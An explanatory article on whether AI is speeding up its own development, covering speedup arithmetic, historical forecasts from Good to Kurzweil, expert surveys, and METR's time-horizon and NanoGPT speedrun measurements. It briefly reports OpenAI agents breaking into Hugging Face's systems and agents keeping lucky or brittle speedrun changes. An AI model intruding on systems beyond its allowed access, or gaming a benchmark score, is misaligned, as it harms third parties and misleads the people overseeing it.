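# How long human researchers will drive progress in machine intelligence, and whether AI is speeding up its own development

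## What drives progress in AI, and what people contribute

AI research is the work of improving artificial intelligence systems by finding new methods, writing code, running experiments, preparing data and testing the results. People did all of it for most of the field's history, but that has changed quickly. At the companies with the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, AI now writes most of the code, and researchers also give it a growing share of the experimental work. It is therefore unclear how long human researchers will continue to set the pace. This matters because the faster AI improves, the less time everyone else has to adjust to it.

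A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, a little at a time, until the model predicts text well or solves the problems its makers set. Researchers improve a model by changing what goes into the training and how the training works, rather than by writing its abilities by hand.

### The inputs

The inputs to AI progress are compute, data and research labour. Compute is computing hardware and its use over time. Laboratories need it to train models and to run the finished ones, but much of it goes to experiments whose results never reach the public. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs. Data once meant mostly text from the internet and demonstrations by experts. It now also includes material that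 models generate, and problems in mathematics or programming on which a model can practise because a computer can check the answers. Research labour is the total research effort of people and AI systems, measured in equivalent human researchers. Until a few years ago, counting human researchers would have measured it well enough.

The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Models also improve through software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and methods with compute held fixed. Economists measure it by how much less compute a laboratory needs to reach the same result. Predicting text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took about 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019, or about two and a half times less each year. Estimates for leading models go as high as tenfold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues use threefold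 in their calculations. The two kinds of growth multiply, so a laboratory with four times the previous year's compute and methods three times as efficient can train a model that would have needed twelve times that year's compute under the old methods.

AI researchers work mainly on the software side of that product, but they need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Staff at the leading laboratories has recently grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips has grown a little over threefold a year. When both grow together, it is hard to tell how much of the software progress came from added researchers rather than added compute. One attempt to estimate how easily one can substitute for the other was inconclusive.

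### From an idea to a trained model

A researcher may suspect that a model would learn faster if a stricter filter removed near-duplicate pages from its training text. Laboratories have more such ideas than they have computers to test them, so someone has to decide which ones to try. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists this choice among a research scientist's tasks, along with designing experiments and dividing up the compute. People still choose what a laboratory works on, but AI systems can help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

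Then someone has to write the filter, the programs that run it over a vast number of pages, and a test of whether it helped. Research engineers used to do this by hand. Now an engineer can describe the result they want and have an AI agent, a model that runs programs and acts on their output, write the code. The engineer's remaining job is to check it. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers must go through such code line by line because the AI too often invents something that does not work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more favorable, reporting that many staff rate the AI's code as roughly equal to human code and that an automated reviewer reads every change. It also acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck.

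The team next tests the filter by training one copy of a small model on the filtered text and another on the old text, then comparing them. An agent can start the runs, watch for crashes and draw the graphs. Interpreting the results takes more judgement, because the difference between the copies may be due to chance, and a change that helps a small model may do little for a large one.

If the team believes the result, it includes the filter with other successful changes in a core training run. Such a run can last three months or more, so a mistake is expensive. Engineers spread the work across many machines, watch for signs of failure and step in during the run, often guided by rules of thumb. Afterwards, researchers test the model's abilities and check whether it behaves safely. Deciding what to test for is itself a research problem. Finally, people decide whether to release the model, train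 it further or hold it back.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sorts the work that the company's researchers give to agents into six phases: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It points out that a failure in any phase can hold up the rest. The researchers' use of agents grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents produced. Human effort has shifted towards choosing the goal and judging the result.

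### How the loop closes

A laboratory that builds a new model uses it for its next round of research as well as providing it to customers. A better model can take over more tasks and do them faster, which adds to the research labour. The added labour finds more improvements, and these go into the next model. This process is called recursive self-improvement. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers use the term for any feedback from models to their own improvement, while others reserve it for research without people or for faster-than-exponential growth. Recursive self-improvement in the first, broader sense already exists.

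Older technologies also contribute to their own development, as when better chips run the software engineers use to design the next chips. AI may differ in how much of the work the product can take over, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. They calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the company now employs. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. They argue that a large speedup is plausible because AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers. This is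 good evidence that labour matters now, but weaker evidence about the effect of adding labour, because ten times more researchers may not help as much as ten times fewer would hurt.

A closed loop also does not have to accelerate. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may stay at the same pace or slow down even as the workforce grows. Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for the case in which AI's contribution is enough to keep progress speeding up without growth in human labour or compute. Even fully automating research would not guarantee this kind of acceleration.

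How quickly AI's improvements can feed back into AI research depends on what it improves. Researchers can use better software almost immediately. A faster program for running experiments is useful the day it is finished, and further training of an existing model can give researchers a better version within weeks, although an entirely new model needs a long training run. Better hardware takes years. AI may help to design a better chip, but a factory then has to make it, and builders have to put up a data centre and supply it with power.

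Better models also create a financial feedback loop, because they bring in revenue and investment that laboratories spend on compute and data. This already happens within single companies, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the version that runs through the whole economy to be slower than the software loop. Arguments about a sudden acceleration therefore depend mostly on software progress.

### Share of work, worker speedup and progress speedup

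Claims that AI is speeding up its own development often conflate three quantities that can differ widely. For example, AI can do most of the research work while progress speeds up only a little. The share of work is how much of the research AI does, such as the fraction of code it writes. The worker speedup is how many times faster a person, or a company's whole research staff, works with AI than without it. The progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period.

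AI speeds up researchers by much less than its share of the work suggests. By May 2026 AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, but coding is only one part of a researcher's job. If coding takes half the working day and AI reduces that time to zero, the researcher finishes the same work at most twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Checking the AI's output also takes time, and some of what AI writes is work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, mentions colleagues who had AI redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Such tasks increase AI's share of the work but add little to the research.

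Researchers can exceed the limit of two by turning to projects that need a lot of code and little else. Kwa allows for this in his estimate for Anthropic, where each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as before. Assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that the new code is as good as the old, he gets a worker speedup of about 2.8. His best guess is nearer 2.5, because he doubts that the new code is quite as valuable.

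More is lost on the way to the progress speedup. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay prompted by a staff survey about one of Anthropic's models, works through the arithmetic for a staff that does everything four times faster. Its experiments still need compute, and the faster staff has no more of that than before. The essay assumes that the pace of software progress follows

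(worker speedup)^0.55 × (growth in experimental compute)^0.45.

If researchers work four times faster but compute stays the same, software progress becomes about 2.15 times faster. By the essay's estimate, software accounts for only about two thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not enlarge. Overall progress therefore becomes roughly 1.75 times faster (two thirds of 2.15, plus one third). To double the pace of progress, researchers would have to work more than five times faster.

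These constants are guesses, and the result depends on them. Redwood Research considers labour exponents as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the progress speedup between 1.3 and 2.1. The two-thirds share for software looks high. If software efficiency grows threefold a year and training compute four- to fivefold, software supplies closer to two fifths of the combined growth, and the speedup falls from 1.75 to about 1.5. Under all of these assumptions, progress gains much less than the staff does.

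Faster progress is not in itself a sign that AI is speeding up its own development. A laboratory that triples its compute is likely to advance faster even if AI doesn't help its researchers at all.

### Where opinion divides

Some people expect human researchers to remain the limiting input for decades, because AI will take over the tasks that are easy to specify and check, and the remaining tasks will then limit progress. Others expect people to keep setting directions and judging results while doing less and less of the work. Anthropic thinks the evidence currently points to this second view. A third group expects AI to replace researchers within years and progress to accelerate. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will start growing from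 thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

Faster AI research need not mean less human involvement. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which research moves very fast but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Much of this is an empirical question. Better measurements would narrow it but may not settle it in advance. Toner and colleagues found that each camp at the workshop could explain away awkward evidence. Someone who expects rapid progress can blame the surrounding software tools when a model fumbles with a mouse and keyboard, while someone who expects a plateau can say that every newly automated task was one of the easy ones.

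The rest depends on what people choose. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Restricting some models can shift compute to others. In August, OpenAI confined its newest class of model to more secure research environments. Within a week, compute for that class fell by 59 per cent in the training work OpenAI tracked, but increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

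## Early forecasts and the mid-century date

The idea that machines might take over their own improvement is older than the name "artificial intelligence", which dates from the mid-1950s. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing argued that machines would soon outstrip people once they could think at all. They would sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and people should expect them to take control at some stage. He gave no date for this and did not describe machines designing other machines. He had made a more modest forecast, with a date, in a 1950 paper. He thought that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of typed conversation. Computers took more than twenty years longer than he predicted to reach that level. When Cameron Jones and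 Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in 2025, questioners took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time.

### Good's argument

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, described how machines might come to improve themselves. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only a little more than that. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

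Good presented his dates as guesses. In 1959 he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. The funder Open Philanthropy quotes this estimate in a 2016 review of old forecasts. In 1962 Good offered 1978 "for what it is worth". By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

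His argument has lasted much better than his dates. The best-known version comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he published in 1965. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
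4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

The last step needs a premise that Good did not state, which is that each gain must be large enough, and come soon enough, to keep the process going. Suppose that the first machine is already better than every human designer, and that each machine takes ten years to design a successor 10 per cent better at design than itself. Design ability then doubles in a little over seventy years, which is too slow to call an explosion. If the gains also halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent.

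Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. Later writers who accepted much of his argument examined this claim. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, made its premise explicit as a "proportionality thesis", under which an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, treats the premise as a question about returns, asking how much more thinking ability a system gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself.

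Good's definition also compares the machine with any single person. Large organisations design modern computers, using a great deal of software, so a machine could outdo each of their engineers without outpacing all of them together. Good's conclusion holds only if such machines are fast enough, or numerous enough, to beat the organisation.

He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading models are indeed very large artificial neural networks. He also expected the machine to surpass people at everything before it took over design, but laboratories gave AI much of their programming while it was still worse than people at other parts of research.

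### The hardware calculation

Later forecasters replaced Good's guesses with a calculation. They estimated how much computation a human brain performs, took the trend in what computers could do for a given price, and found the year in which the two met. If computers double in power every *T* years, that year is

start year + *T* × log₂(brain's computation ÷ computer's present computation).

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina. He chose the retina because scientists understood it well and robot-vision programs already did similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs around 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000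 times as large as the retina, so he put the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

To check his brain estimate, Moravec pointed to Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. If the estimate is right, Kasparov was applying about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible but had no independent way to measure it.

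He then asked when this much computing would cost about $1,000. Supercomputers would reach that capacity sooner, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when there were millions of "inexpensive original-model humans". A personal computer of 1997 ran at roughly 100 MIPS, a million times too slow, and a millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. The table shows the year each rate implies, for Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and for one a thousand times higher.

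| Doubling time | Brain at 10¹⁴ operations per second | Brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2017 | 2027 |
| 18 months | 2027 | 2042 |
| 24 months | 2037 | 2057 |

Moravec expected the hardware in the 2020s and thought the pace of progress would make humanlike robots possible before the middle of the century. The table also helps explain why people who disagreed about the brain's computing power arrived at similar dates. With exponential growth, a thousandfold difference between estimates adds only ten doublings, or 10 to 20 years.

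The higher estimate is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He used Moravec's figure as his lower estimate. He compared the brain with the fastest supercomputer instead of a $1,000 machine, so his dates are earlier: 2004 to 2008 for the lower estimate and about 2015 to 2024 for the higher one. AI researchers might wait up to another decade for access to such machines.

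Bostrom had less evidence for his forecast about software. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic learning principles in about fifteen years. He expected superintelligence soon after AI reached human level, because AIs would help build better AIs. Developers could also copy one system's skills into another, and even an AI with unimproved software would think twice as fast each time hardware speed doubled.

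In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already used the hardware trend to argue that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress to become much faster after that, perhaps with major changes within days or months. These forecasts were not fully independent, because Vinge cited Moravec for the hardware trend and Bostrom used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

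The most famous mid-century date is 2045, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, reconstructs how he reached it. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world would be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new machines would provide at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for all living human brains together. He did not consider this a profound enough change, so he placed the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

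AI Impacts found no clear reason for choosing a billion. Had Kurzweil chosen parity with humanity, the same reasoning would have given the early 2030s. He also assumed that hardware would improve from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about fifteen years. That takes 30 doublings, or one every six months, which is twice the fastest rate Moravec reported. The publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil still gives the 2045 date and says AI will exceed human levels of intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

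### What the calculation left out

Much of the hardware arrived on time. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed Moravec's brain estimate by 2005, and the Summit supercomputer passed Bostrom's higher estimate in 2018. In the early 2020s, graphics cards costing one or two thousand dollars reached around 10¹⁴ operations per second. Human-level AI did not arrive with any of these machines. Bostrom observed in 2005 that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough, and in 2008 he gave superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance by 2033. According to the wiki page *Hans Moravec*, Moravec had made an earlier prediction, in 1988, that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and he was almost exactly right about the processing power.

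An estimate of the brain's computation is at best an estimate of the computation needed to run a mind. Someone also has to find a learning method that works and then pay to train the system, which takes far more computation than a few seconds of use. Moravec expected large computers at a factory to do the training and cheap robots to run copies of the result, but he still dated the arrival of AI by the price of the robot's computer. Laboratories now spend far more than his $20 million on training a single model, because they can sell its use to millions of customers.

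In a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based her forecast on the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Such a model would have effects rivalling those of the industrial revolution. Her lowest biological comparison was the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. Her highest was all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Estimates in between were based on how much more training neural networks need as they grow. She weighted the estimates, then projected cheaper hardware, better algorithms and higher spending. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

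Yudkowsky objected that Cotra was repeating Moravec's 1988 method. Her version accounts for training, which Moravec's omitted, but its estimates span 17 orders of magnitude, so the forecast depends heavily on the weight given to each. In 2022 the largest training runs passed the compute estimate based on a human childhood without transformative results, though she had given that comparison little weight. That year she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think models good at AI research might be enough to bring about the transformation.

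### What the experts expected

Surveys produced forecasts without requiring anyone to estimate the brain's computation. In 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom polled four groups, including the most-cited AI researchers and people at conferences on general AI, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Just under a third of those they invited replied. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Both teams asked about "high-level machine intelligence" but defined it differently.

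| Survey | Respondents | Definition of the milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | A machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | Same as in 2016 | about 2060 |
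| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | Same as in 2016 | 2047 |

Müller and Bostrom's figure is the median answer, while Grace and colleagues averaged their respondents' probability curves. Respondents in the surveys were told to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. The questions were about feasibility, so a machine would count even if no employer had adopted it.

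The forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. In 2023 the forecast date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast for either question.

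The experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012–13 did not expect superintelligence to follow immediately after human-level machines. They gave it a median probability of 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty years.

Respondents in 2023 gave a date thirteen years earlier than respondents in 2022 did, and their date for all occupations was 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022. None of the years in the table has arrived, so nobody can score these forecasts directly yet. But such a large revision in a single year is good evidence that the earlier respondents had underestimated how soon language models would become useful. Most forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 give even earlier dates.

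Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reproduces a chart in which Grace combined published individual predictions with surveys. She noted a cluster around 2040 to 2050, though the full set of predictions spanned about a century. Counting the forecasts overstates the support for a mid-century date, because many relied on the same hardware trend and people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to work on it. Coefficient Giving reports that Grace also suspected predictions of earlier dates were more likely to be published.

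In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions and found that the most common placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions contradicted one another and resembled both non-experts' predictions and earlier ones that had failed. Good's guesses and Moravec's 1988 prediction fit the 15-to-25-year pattern, but Kurzweil's date of 2045 was 40 years away when he published it. A habit of placing AI about twenty years ahead therefore explains some of the dates, but the hardware calculation explains others.

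### Whether there is a handover

Most of these forecasts assume a moment when machines reach human level and take over. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described this idea in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 chapter that argued for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 but gave no precise date. They wrote that once an AI is better than people at designing AI, every improvement it makes to itself also "improves the intelligence that does the improving".

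Others doubt that there will be any such moment. In an online discussion of the chapter, one commenter pointed out that people had not designed computers "on their own" for decades. He argued that a symbiosis in which automation gradually reduces the human part would produce a different growth curve from a sudden takeoff at human level. The philosopher Magnus Vinding develops the same view in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Engineers already depend on programs for calculations no person could do, so superhuman abilities have long contributed to the design of new machines, and growth has continued without an abrupt explosion.

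Vinding's main example is the chip maker Intel, which the software engineer Ramez Naam wrote about in 2010. Intel's engineers design new chips on computers built from earlier ones, yet the company's growth slowed as it became larger, as did Google's. Vinding adds that even a million times as many software developers would soon run short of something else, such as hardware or energy. He sees the question of whether intelligence can explode as equivalent to whether the whole economy can.

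The history of chips gives this view some support. Moravec reports that workstations replaced drafting boards in the 1980s and took over more and more design steps. The time needed to produce a new generation of computers fell from two years to less than nine months, and performance began to double faster. This looks like a feedback loop speeding up, although the industry was also becoming richer and more competitive. The acceleration did not last. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the performance of graphics processors per dollar had doubled only about every two and a half years since 2006, even though design software had kept improving.

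Vinge wrote that if machine intelligence proved much harder than he expected, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. On his account, the hardware trend that forecasters extrapolated already relied on machines taking over more of the design.

The Intel comparison is less convincing for fully automated AI research. Naam's evidence is about company growth, measured by things such as revenue and staff, and a company can grow more slowly while its products improve as fast as before. Intel's loop also runs through factories, so it is much slower than one that runs through software. Finally, faster chips never gave Intel more engineers, whereas a laboratory with an AI system that could do an engineer's whole job could add engineers by running more copies, as long as it had the compute.

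Those who expect full automation to differ in kind from partial automation rely on this last point, because under Amdahl's law any essential work left to people limits the overall speedup. Suppose AI does its share of research a hundred times faster than people do, and people do the rest at their old speed. If AI does half the work, research goes about twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes about nine times as fast, at 99 per cent about fifty times, and at 100 per cent a hundred times. The speedup rises smoothly as the human share falls, as Vinding's view would suggest, but automating the last tenth of the work adds far more than automating the first nine tenths. Research could therefore speed up modestly for a long time and then very rapidly near the end.

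This calculation assumes that experiments and hardware also keep up, which Vinding doubts, and that the list of tasks is fixed. If new work for people keeps appearing, the human share may never reach zero. If people still did a tenth of the work, research would run at less than ten times its old speed, however capable the AI became.

Experience so far doesn't show which of the two views is right. AI writes most of Anthropic's code, yet Kwa estimates only a modest speedup for workers there. Gains of this size are consistent with gradual change, but also with a sharp change that comes once AI takes over the last human tasks.

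Forecasts of when machines will match people at every task are a poor guide to when people will stop setting the pace of research. AI could take over nearly all research while remaining worse than people at plumbing or surgery, so people might stop setting the pace well before the forecast date. They might also keep setting it after AI reaches human level on most research tasks, if the few tasks still left to people delay all the others.

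## Which AI research tasks AI systems can do on their own

To measure how hard a research task is, testers usually have human experts attempt it first and record how long they take or how well they do. The testers then give the same task to an AI agent to attempt alone. Agents now finish many well-defined tasks that take an expert hours, and some that take days. They do much worse when a task has no clear score, as is often the case in AI research.

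### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether each attempt succeeded. METR hires skilled people with an average of about five years of relevant experience and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

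An agent then attempts each task six times. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the value of *t* at which the formula gives one half. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the agent should succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

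The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires are new to each task, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

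*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, or grown a little more than threefold a year. Progress has since sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that before its latest revision the plot showed a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

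METR's measurements became less precise as the models improved. Finding the point where an agent fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that it fails, and METR was running out of them. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A model released two and a half months earlier had a horizon of about five hours. Even the larger set had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed the human time for those instead of measuring it. By May 2026, METR was warning that any figure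 above 16 hours was unreliable.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if METR's timings were all off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

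Even if the length of tasks AI can do doubles at a steady rate, the tasks may not get harder for AI at a steady rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks taking people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Increasing task length from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

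METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks from AI research. Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

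### The NanoGPT speedrun

A time horizon depends on whether an agent succeeds or fails, but many research problems have no definite end point. An engineer can always try to make a program faster, for example. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, tested this kind of work with seven machine-learning problems, which 61 experts attempted for eight hours at a time. When people and agents had two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours each, the people were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours each, they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now long out of date, but the results showed that a comparison between people and AI can depend on how much time they are given.

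The NanoGPT speedrun has a much longer history of human work. It is a public contest to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, as quickly as possible. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a fixed level of accuracy in predicting web text, but they can change almost any part of the training method. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

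In April, METR (2026) classified these records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Adaptations of existing work made it another 3.0 times faster, and new inventions another 1.6 times. Most of the borrowing came early, and only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. That early invention was Muon, a method of adjusting a model's numbers during training, which developers have since used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

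Four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but most recent human ideas weren't deep either. One agent found that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. It is unclear how much the human partners guided the agents or how many failed attempts came first.

To make a fairer comparison, METR (2026) estimated what further progress costs when people do the work. Two prolific contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours per 1 per cent. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the six records that METR could check, so METR multiplied them all by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours of human work per 1 per cent gain. At $150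 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The figure is probably too low, because it leaves out much of the time contributors spent thinking and all the earlier research they drew on. Most of the hours it counts went into ideas that failed. Compute cost each of the two contributors only $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records, and one of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

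METR then started six AI models from record 78, which took about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. At METR's rate, people would cut the training time by about 4 per cent for that money. Claude Opus 4.8 cut it by about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 per cent. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the programs again. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will sometimes keep one that was fast only by chance.

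METR summarises such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These amounts depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1 per cent gain takes $1,000 of human work, the horizons fall to $120 and $160. If it takes $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. Even $14,400 is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates has gone into the contest.

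The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70 per cent of them, but those accounted for only 50 to 60 per cent of the speedup. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, which the agent made after studying where each training step lost time. He rejected other changes as brittle, such as Opus 4.8's making the program stop the first time it reached the target accuracy. Much of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs", and GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants. People more often submitted changes that would also help with other models.

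Agents working alone therefore added very little to this contest. The test was hard because people and earlier agents had already found the easier improvements, and METR's setup wasted money on experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The test didn't measure how much people could achieve with an agent's help.

### PostTrainBench

The speedrun covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The resulting "base model" is poor at following instructions, so developers use post-training to turn it into a useful assistant, for example by training it on good answers. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do post-training on their own.

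Each agent had one H100 chip and ten hours to improve a small base model's score on a test. The agent had to find or create its own training data and write all the code. The four base models and seven tests made 28 combinations. The table gives the results for the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged over the four models.

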